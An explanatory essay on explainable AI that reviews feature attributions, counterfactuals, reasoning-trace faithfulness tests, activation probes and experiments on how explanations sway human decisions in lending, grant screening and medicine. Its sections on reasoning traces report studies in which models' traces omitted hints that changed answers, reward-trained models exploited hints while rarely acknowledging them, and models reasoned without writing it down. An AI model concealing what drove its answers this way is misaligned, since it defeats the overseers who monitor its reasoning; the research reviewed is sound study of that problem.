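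The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models people actually train may be better behaved. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested both uses. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that look only at the neighbourhood of a case did much better on some tables of measurements, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results are strong evidence against the usual way of reading the charts. They do not affect the narrower statement that oxygen accounts for 13 of the 20 points between this patient and a named comparison patient.

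Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Being certain can take many runs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. But a physician who wants to know what the model would output if the oxygen reading were 95% needs only one run. A box where she can type that number would probably help her more than a bar chart.

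### One refusal, many counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the result of such a run in a sentence. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true, which is an advantage over an attribution. But a single decision has many true counterfactuals.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by taking their income in thousands of dollars, adding 2 points for each year in their present job, and subtracting their debts in thousands. It lends to anyone with at least 39 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000, three years in the job and debts of $12,000 gets 40 + 6 − 12 = 34 points, so the bank refuses. It would have approved the loan if any of the following had been true:

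- Her income had been $5,000 higher.
- Her debts had been $5,000 lower.
- She had been in her job for another two and a half years.
- Her income had been $3,000 higher and her debts $2,000 lower.

There are endless other combinations of changes. The applicant sees the one that the bank's software selects, so whoever designed the software or set its options made the choice. A common rule is to choose the smallest change, but somebody must first decide whether two and a half years is a smaller change than $5,000. The designer may also exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

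The bank's interests can differ from the applicant's. If the model also used her postcode, and a different postcode would have got her the loan, she would want to know that before deciding whether to appeal. The bank could instead tell her only about her income, and that explanation would pass a check for faithfulness because it is true. She would be better off with several counterfactuals, or with the chance to ask about changes she chooses.

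Even a true counterfactual can be bad advice. If the applicant takes a new job that pays $5,000 more, her years in the job go back to zero and her score falls to 45 + 0 − 12 = 33. The counterfactual correctly described the model with every other input held fixed, but changing jobs also changes her years in the job. The physician can't make the patient younger, but she can use a counterfactual to see how much the estimate would change if the oxygen reading came from a loose sensor.

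### Testing a reasoning trace

A language model's reasoning trace seems to be the most direct account of how it reached its answer, because the model writes the trace first. Researchers test traces by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it.

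Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint had changed the answer, it was acknowledged in the trace in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training by reward led models to exploit hints more often, this was acknowledged in their traces less than 2% of the time.

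Young then tested DeepSeek-R1 again, along with 11 other open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and 69.7% of the traces from those runs contained an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not do clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier test, and his broader standard for an acknowledgement.

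The rate depends heavily on the standard used. For the hint about the professor, it was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the trace depended on the hint, and 97.3% when any mention of the professor's opinion counted. Many traces evidently mention that opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. None of these percentages measures the share of traces that are honest.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces in Young's study also acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This is a problem for users of commercial models, who often can't read the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries instead of the raw text in May 2026, and several of Anthropic's newest models showed no reasoning by default.

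The source of a hint also affects whether a model's trace records the hint's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 recent open-weight models clues to a user's opinions, such as political ones, then asked for a view on a related question. Some clues were in the user's message and others in a document that the model had apparently retrieved. When the answer matched the user's opinions, every model's trace was less likely to record a decision to adapt the answer if the clue came from a document than if it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Every model also did worse when it had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably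 help.

A hospital's language model would get most of its information from retrieved records, so a referring doctor's confident guess in a letter might influence the diagnosis without appearing in the trace as a reason. This is only a possibility, because Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not diagnoses. A hospital could test it by adding such letters to copies of old records.

Models can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. In that paper, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. Asking a model to explain itself afterwards does not solve this problem. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026),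 researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces, and the models acted on it but then gave explanations that did not reflect it.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a reasonable criticism of such tests, which is that they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Whether a trace acknowledges the hint also doesn't establish whether the rest of the trace is accurate. Traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The written steps of a long dose calculation are thus probably a better guide to what the model did than a paragraph of reasons for an answer it could have given at once. The same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *What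 affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text.

A trace is still worth reading if the physician can see it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. If the trace for the breathless patient cites last year's X-ray, she has found a probable error she can correct. She learns much less from a trace that contains nothing suspicious, because traces in the tests often omitted what changed the answer.

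She can also test a particular reason. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method for changing the input factors that a trace presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If the trace gives the clear X-ray as the main reason for a low estimate, the hospital can substitute a report of a shadow on the lung. If the estimate stayed at 30%, that would be good evidence that the stated reason was not the real one.

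### Looking inside a language model

Developers can also examine the network instead of the text. As a language model processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a particular kind of behaviour. OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of the monitoring system it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists activations and circuits (pathways through the network) among five sources of evidence for people who oversee AI systems.

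For now, this helps developers and auditors much more than it helps the physician. She normally can't access a commercial model's activations, and somebody would have to measure the probe's error rate too. A probe might detect that the network has encoded the blood culture order, but that wouldn't show that the 30% estimate depended on it, because a network can encode a fact without using it. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the estimate changed. A supplier could do this when investigating a whole class of errors, but it isn't yet a practical way to get reasons for one patient's diagnosis during a shift.

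### Models simple enough to read

All these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read in the first place, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. A short explanation can't match a complicated model for every patient, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model.

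Suppose the hospital replaced its model with a list of points: 3 for a shadow on the X-ray, 2 for low oxygen, 1 for a raised white cell count and 1 for fever. The breathless patient has 3 points, and 30% of past patients with 3 points had pneumonia. The list is the whole calculation, so the physician doesn't have to rely on a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. She can see that the clear X-ray and normal temperature added nothing, and that the swollen leg isn't counted. If someone mistyped the temperature and the patient really has a fever, the physician can look up the figure for 4 points.

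*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It advises developers to always aim for a readable model that is just as accurate, and says most never try.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and the history of the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of death partly supports it. In the 1990s, the neural network predicted deaths considerably better than a standard statistical formula, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers still decided against using it, because a set of readable rules learned from the same data had revealed the asthma pattern, and they feared that the network contained other patterns they could not see. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes on pneumonia data, and physicians could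 inspect and correct how it handled asthma.

For tables of measurements like these, Rudin's advice is sound. A hospital should ask the supplier to test a readable model on the same patients and to justify the black box by the difference in accuracy. The advice is harder to follow for images and free text. Rudin says readable models could replace black boxes in computer vision too, but the models she has in mind compare parts of an image with stored examples, and a neural network still computes the similarity. A list of points could not replace the system in the Swedish breast-screening trial. A hospital that refused to use such a system because nobody can read it could find fewer cancers.

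Critics also doubt that people understand the models they can read. A tree with 500 branches is readable only one branch at a time. Even a single line can mislead. A physician who reads in a model that asthma lowers the risk of death does not learn from it that the reason is faster treatment. Slack and colleagues cite legal research showing that discrimination can be hard to detect in a completely transparent model, because a permitted input may be correlated with a forbidden one. A loan officer could read every line of a scoring formula that never mentions race and fail to notice that the points for postcode have nearly the same effect as points for race would.

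## What explanations do to decisions outside medicine

Even a completely faithful explanation does not guarantee a better decision. For example, a loan officer who has read all of a scoring formula can still miss its effect on applicants from certain postcodes. To test whether explanations help, researchers give some people an AI's output alone and others the same output with an explanation, then compare the two groups' decisions. The participants are often members of the public, working on tasks such as judging whether a used car is overpriced or whether a student will pass a course.

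### When an explanation raises accuracy

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, f how often people end up right when the AI is right, and o how often they end up right when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × o

Here o is the rate of corrective override, which means rejecting a wrong output and reaching the right answer. Overreliance means following an output when it is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, a person given a wrong output must do one or the other, so a corrective override rate of 40% implies an overreliance rate of 60%.

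Suppose an explanation raises f by g points and lowers o by h points. It improves accuracy if:

a × g > (1 − a) × h

If an AI is right 75% of the time, this holds whenever h is less than three times g. People can become noticeably worse at catching errors and still make more correct decisions, because correct outputs are three times as common as wrong ones.

An explanation can raise accuracy without containing any useful information. Suppose it makes people follow the AI in 10 more cases out of every 100, whether the AI is right or wrong. With two possible answers, f goes up by 10 points and o goes down by 10. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. If the AI is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points. Such an explanation raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can't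 show whether the explanation helped people tell good outputs from bad ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured f and o separately. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car, and three car experts determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations of the advice.

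With explanations, f rose from 69.9% to 74.6% and o fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. The formula gives:

- Without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4%
- With explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4%

The 3-point gain was barely statistically significant. The rise in f was clearer, while the fall in o was small enough to be due to chance. People followed the advice more often when they had an explanation, but the researchers found no evidence that this depended on whether the advice was correct. We would expect this result if the explanations only persuaded people to follow a fairly accurate AI, although they may also have informed people a little.

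The experiment also tested a different kind of openness by showing half of the participants two additional verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. This raised f from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered o from 41.9% to 35.8%. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A bank should therefore check how accurate the AI in an experiment was before copying a successful display for a weaker system.

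The extra verdicts led participants to follow the AI more when the two agreed, but didn't make them more cautious when the two conflicted. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time in both cases. Participants were sensible to take agreement as a good sign, since two separate assessments that match are usually better evidence than one, but they couldn't have told from the screen that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right in this study.

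The groups' accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, but they would have scored 75%, the same as the AI alone, if they had always followed its advice. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those cases the advice was right. For people like these, a persuasive explanation helps mainly by discouraging them from using their own judgement, which weakens the case for putting a person in charge of the decision.

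### The average over 33 studies

The used-car result is fairly typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from many fields, in which people sorted cases into categories and the researchers knew the right answers. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had the predictions alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

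A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary. It was 11.5 percentage points in the used-car experiment, so an effect of 0.52 standard deviations would be about 6 points there, and an effect of 0.09 about 1 point. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the prediction.

Even the 1 point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or excluding participants after the experiment had begun. The advantage of explanations over predictions alone was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. The 0.05 advantage is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Haag left out only the high-risk studies, the average advantage fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero.

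The type of explanation made no significant difference. The advantage over predictions alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit and a modest harm are both consistent with these studies.

An average close to zero could result from explanations that help a lot in some tasks and do a lot of damage in others. Haag thinks an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. This is plausible, but the analysis didn't measure fit, and the results varied less than the theory might suggest. Much of the variation came from five unusual results, and removing them left the average at 0.10.

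A more serious limitation is that Haag compared only accuracy, so the average gain of 0.09 could come from people catching more errors or from people following the AI more. The analysis also didn't cover rationales written by language models, which are now the explanations people see most often.

### Written explanations

Jacqueline Lane and colleagues tested written explanations on a real decision. MIT Solve runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, and its reviewers first decide which applications go to the judges. According to a UMass seminar announcement, 72 experts and 156 community reviewers made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries in a global health equity competition. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and the third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

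According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which summarises the 2026 version of the paper, reviewers made better decisions with recommendations without rationales than they made alone. When the same recommendations included rationales, reviewers followed them more often but decided no better than they did alone. The researchers, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, report that rationales made reviewers especially likely to accept recommendations to reject. Reviewers turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept, and made fewer corrective overrides, which the researchers call "productive overrides".

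This is better evidence than most experiments provide, because the reviewers were doing their usual kind of work on real applications. But the study counted disagreement with the expert panel as an error, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one might make fewer mistakes, but it would probably write more convincing rationales for those it did make.

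The accuracy formula weights all mistakes equally, but in this kind of work some are worse than others. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 100 applications, of which 80 are weak and 20 are good. Adding a rationale raises the share of these recommendations that reviewers follow by 10 percentage points, for weak and good applications alike. Reviewers then reject 8 more weak applications and 2 more good ones, a net gain of 6 correct decisions. But if losing a good application is more than four times as bad as letting a weak one through, the rationale has done harm. At an early stage it easily could be, since a weak application that gets through only takes up some of the judges' reading time, while a good one that is rejected is lost.

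*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold rationales. That is reasonable for what reviewers see, at least until someone finds a rationale that doesn't have this effect. It doesn't mean applicants should get no reasons, because applicants use reasons differently from reviewers. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the organisation has explored giving applicants AI-written rationales as feedback but is not ready to do so.

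Using more neutral language may not solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 people predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

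None of the three explanation styles significantly changed accuracy, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations, which were full of exaggeration, had less effect, perhaps because readers found them off-putting.

When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that people with explanations followed more of both, but much of the increase was in wrong predictions. The formula shows how this could leave accuracy unchanged. The AI was right roughly 70% of the time, so following 3 points more of the right predictions adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points to accuracy, and following 7 points more of the wrong ones subtracts 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis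 in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall accuracy.

An explanation may do the most harm when the input is wrong. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They gave the forecasting model false past consumption figures for some weeks, too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. A language model then turned the forecasting model's SHAP scores into a clear written explanation. Readers recognised 30% of the forecasts based on false figures as unreliable without the explanation, and 15% with it.

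The readers in this experiment were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that had written the explanations. The result is therefore direct evidence only about using one language model to check another, which many organisations now do, but it illustrates a problem that could affect human readers too. The explanations described the SHAP scores correctly, and the scores reflected what the model had done with the figures it received. This accuracy did not protect readers, because the explanation gave a plausible account of a calculation from false data. Someone who knew that the January figure was impossibly low would have learned more from seeing it next to its usual range than from the explanation.

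### Reasoning traces, and arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of written explanation for answers that readers can't easily check. Participants, who had finished high school, each saw eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

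There were five groups of 25 people. One saw the answers alone. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. The paper reports how often people accepted wrong answers, and subtracting those figures from 100% shows how often they caught them:

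| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

(Accuracy should equal the average of the other two figures in each row, since half the answers were right. In some rows it is about a point off, because the paper's tables differ slightly.)

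Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this description of the traces. People who saw the traces accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and caught the same share of wrong ones. If the traces were merely persuasive, people would have accepted more wrong answers too. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 with either the traces or the two-sided arguments.

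The description fits the one-sided arguments better. People who saw them accepted almost 14 points more of the right answers and caught about 4 points fewer of the wrong ones. Pure persuasion would have changed both figures by the same amount, so even these arguments did not work by persuasion alone.

The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was 47.3% for people who saw the answer alone, higher than in any group that saw an explanation. It was 41.9% for people who saw traces and 40.9% for those who saw arguments on both sides. The paper suggests that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That is probably right, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some basis for judging.

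The experiment suggests that traces don't help people catch errors, while two-sided arguments might. But the difference between them is only 7 points, and each figure rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so chance would often produce a difference of that size. The 15-point rise in accepted right answers is harder to attribute to chance, but someone should repeat the experiment with several times as many people before anyone designs a product around the result.

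If the rates did hold up, the better display would depend on how often the AI is right. Traces and two-sided arguments gave equal accuracy because the researchers had made half the answers wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would give 0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0 = 72% for traces and 0.9 × 67.7 + 0.1 × 53.1 = 66% for two-sided arguments. With one that is right 30% of the time, two-sided arguments would give 57% and traces 55%. These figures are only illustrations, because people might well change their habits if they knew how good the AI was. In the 90% case, accepting every answer would be more accurate than using either display. Two-sided arguments would be preferable there if accepting wrong answers did much more damage than doubting right ones.

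A larger experiment tested how well people spot mistakes in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one case each: a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. Participants had to say whether it contained a factual or logical error.

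Participants flagged 69% of the texts in which the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those in which the reasoning left out an important step or fact. Even the 39% overstates their skill, because they also flagged 15.5% of the texts with no error. They found fewer errors when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "it is evident that", although these phrases did not measurably change how much they said they trusted the model.

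Omissions were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in models' unaltered reasoning. This is a problem for supervising a language model by reading its traces, because tests with planted hints have found that traces often leave out what changed the answer. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but can notice an omission only by already knowing what should be there. Park and colleagues had also told their participants to look for errors, so a busy loan officer who had not been warned would probably find fewer.

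### Why a reason can reassure without informing

An explanation should make a reader more confident in an answer only if a wrong answer would have been less likely to come with that explanation. Suppose an AI is right in 750 of 1,000 cases and writes a convincing explanation 90% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. Convincing explanations then accompany 675 right answers and 225 wrong ones. A reader who sees one should think the answer has a 75% chance of being right, the same as before she saw it.

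Suppose that an AI gets 750 of 1,000 answers right, and writes convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers but only 60% of its wrong ones. Convincing explanations then accompany 675 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so seeing one raises the chance that the answer is right from 75% to 82%. The reader learns much more from an unconvincing explanation, which lowers the chance to 43% because such explanations accompany 75 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

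When participants in Palod and colleagues' study found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the AI's answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% but judged correctly 67% of the time. They also rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful way to understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments after the answer was finished.

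Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. A clear, well-organised argument from a person is some evidence of competence, because it takes knowledge and effort to produce. Readers who judge a language model the same way give it credit for writing that it produces easily. Park and colleagues' result on confident phrases fits this account, since a few added words made errors harder to see.

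An explanation also persuades by fitting the facts. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people proposed interpretations of objective data to others. The interpretations changed what the others believed, and those that fitted the data more closely were more persuasive. The proposers knew this and tailored their interpretations accordingly. A language model that has to justify refusing a loan can do the same. It can almost always find a few true facts that count against the applicant, such as a recent change of job, and leave out those in her favour, so checking each sentence against the file will reveal no errors.

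Readers may then mistake having read a reason for understanding the case. Lane and colleagues, whom Wright quotes, call this an "illusion of explanatory depth". The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in 2002 to describe how people think they know how an everyday object such as a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. A reviewer who had to write down her own reasons for rejecting an application might discover that she had none, but she doesn't have to write any when she can read the AI's.

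A reason can sometimes persuade people even when it explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost exactly as many as when the person gave a real reason. When the person wanted to copy 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People evidently paid more attention to the content of the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

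Lukassen and colleagues tested the same idea on their language-model readers, who saw a forecast with no explanation, with its own explanation, or with one from a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy hardly differed. They conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. They may be right, but the effects are tiny, and the effect of mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance. They also cite work by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users rated empty explanations as just as satisfying as useful ones. If so, a company can't tell useful explanations from empty ones by asking users whether they like them.

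### Explanations that people choose not to see

All these experiments showed participants the explanation. In practice, people can often choose whether to open it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied that choice in an experiment with real loans. According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants decided for a private lender whether to approve two $10,000 loans or only one. They had access to an AI's predictions of default risk and to explanations of those predictions.

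According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the borrower repaid, so they, like the lender, gained from repayment. Harvard D3 reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the scores than those with a fixed bonus, yet they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

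Participants who stood to gain from repayment seem to have avoided the explanations because of what they might find there. Some explanations revealed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-white, and participants who saw this were more likely to reject its recommendation, even though following it would have made the lender more money. By not looking, those who stood to gain could keep their bonus with a clear conscience. When Chan removed the demographic details, or presented the explanations as purely financial, the difference between the two groups largely disappeared. This suggests that participants weren't simply avoiding extra reading, since they would then have avoided those explanations too.

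An explanation can improve a decision by showing that an accurate prediction rests on something the decision maker should not use. Whether a borrower will repay is not the only thing that matters in lending, and a lender that charges women more because they are women may also be breaking the law. Under the accuracy formula, however, these explanations would be harmful, because f goes down when the AI predicts repayment correctly and an explanation leads someone to reject its advice.

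*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar benefit. In the experiment, 48 people made simulated parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by information about bias. The researchers generated this information at random instead of taking it from a working model. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to being told that an AI is biased. A real explanation would first have to detect the bias, and feature attributions can fail to do so, especially if a supplier wants to hide it.

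Chan's results are a good reason not to put such information behind an optional button, particularly for staff whose pay depends on the loans they approve. A lender should also examine the pattern of its decisions centrally, so that the check doesn't depend on whether a loan officer wants to know.

In Chan's second experiment, participants had some private information about the borrower, and the explanations helped them combine it with the AI's prediction and decide more accurately. They still undervalued the explanations when they had to say how much they would pay for them. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through what they would do differently depending on what an explanation revealed.

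Suppose a loan officer has heard that an applicant's employer is about to close. If the explanation shows that the score depends on the applicant's salary and ten years in the same job, the officer should lower the estimate. If it shows that the score already includes a warning about the employer, the officer should leave the estimate alone.

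## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Like the loan officer, a clinician often has information the model lacks. She can examine the patient and check a stated reason against her years of training. Experiments show that a wrong suggestion can still badly mislead trained readers, even though these advantages should make a clinician better than most people at catching wrong outputs.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

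In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Radiologists sort mammograms into numbered categories by how suspicious they look, and each mammogram in the study came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

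| Radiologists | Chose the right category after a right suggestion | Chose the right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table has no results for the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap only roughly measures the harm. Choosing a neighbouring category also counted as wrong, although it would not always change the patient's care. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a signal for further research because it comes from single studies or limited designs.

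These radiologists saw a category and no reasons for it. With reasons, they might have noticed that some of the suggestions made no sense.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Their 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. The cases resembled that of the breathless patient in the emergency department.

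Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw some cases with predictions from a sound model and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One bias made the model rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change in accuracy with a heat map as well |
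|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted features unrelated to the disease. When the model was responding to age, for example, a heat map could mark low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. Such implausible explanations should have been a warning, but the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps could have helped a fair amount or done slight harm.

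One likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. On a chest X-ray the ribs lie over the lungs, so a clinician who sees a bright patch on the heat map can easily assume that the output is based on something in the lung. The sentence "this estimate is high mainly because the patient is over 80" would have been much harder to misread, but the experiment did not test written explanations.

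### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compares heat maps with written explanations in two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten of the 12.

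All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some saw a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. A separate model had made the diagnosis. The researchers gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and prompted it for reasons, so its explanations were arguments for the diagnosis and could not show how the other model had reached it.

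The table shows how far accuracy moved from its unaided level, which averaged 69.7%. All figures are in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain and the largest loss. Lead author Orson Xu gives the same two figures for the published version, rounded to 13% and 21%, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The overall gain was positive because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, people with written explanations do as well as people with no AI when:

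a × 13.4 = (1 − a) × 21.1

This gives a = 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%. If the AI were right half the time, written explanations would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

The verdict alone has almost the same break-even point, 63%, so most of the danger comes from the AI's advice and not from the explanation. If the designer of a skin-checking app adds a written explanation to the verdict, it adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong, so it helps overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. These thresholds assume that people would follow a worse AI just as readily. They also rest on differences that are partly uncertain. Chance could explain the 2.9-point overall advantage of written explanations over the verdict alone. It is less likely to explain why the gap between results for right and wrong verdicts was wider with written explanations, a difference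 that was statistically significant.

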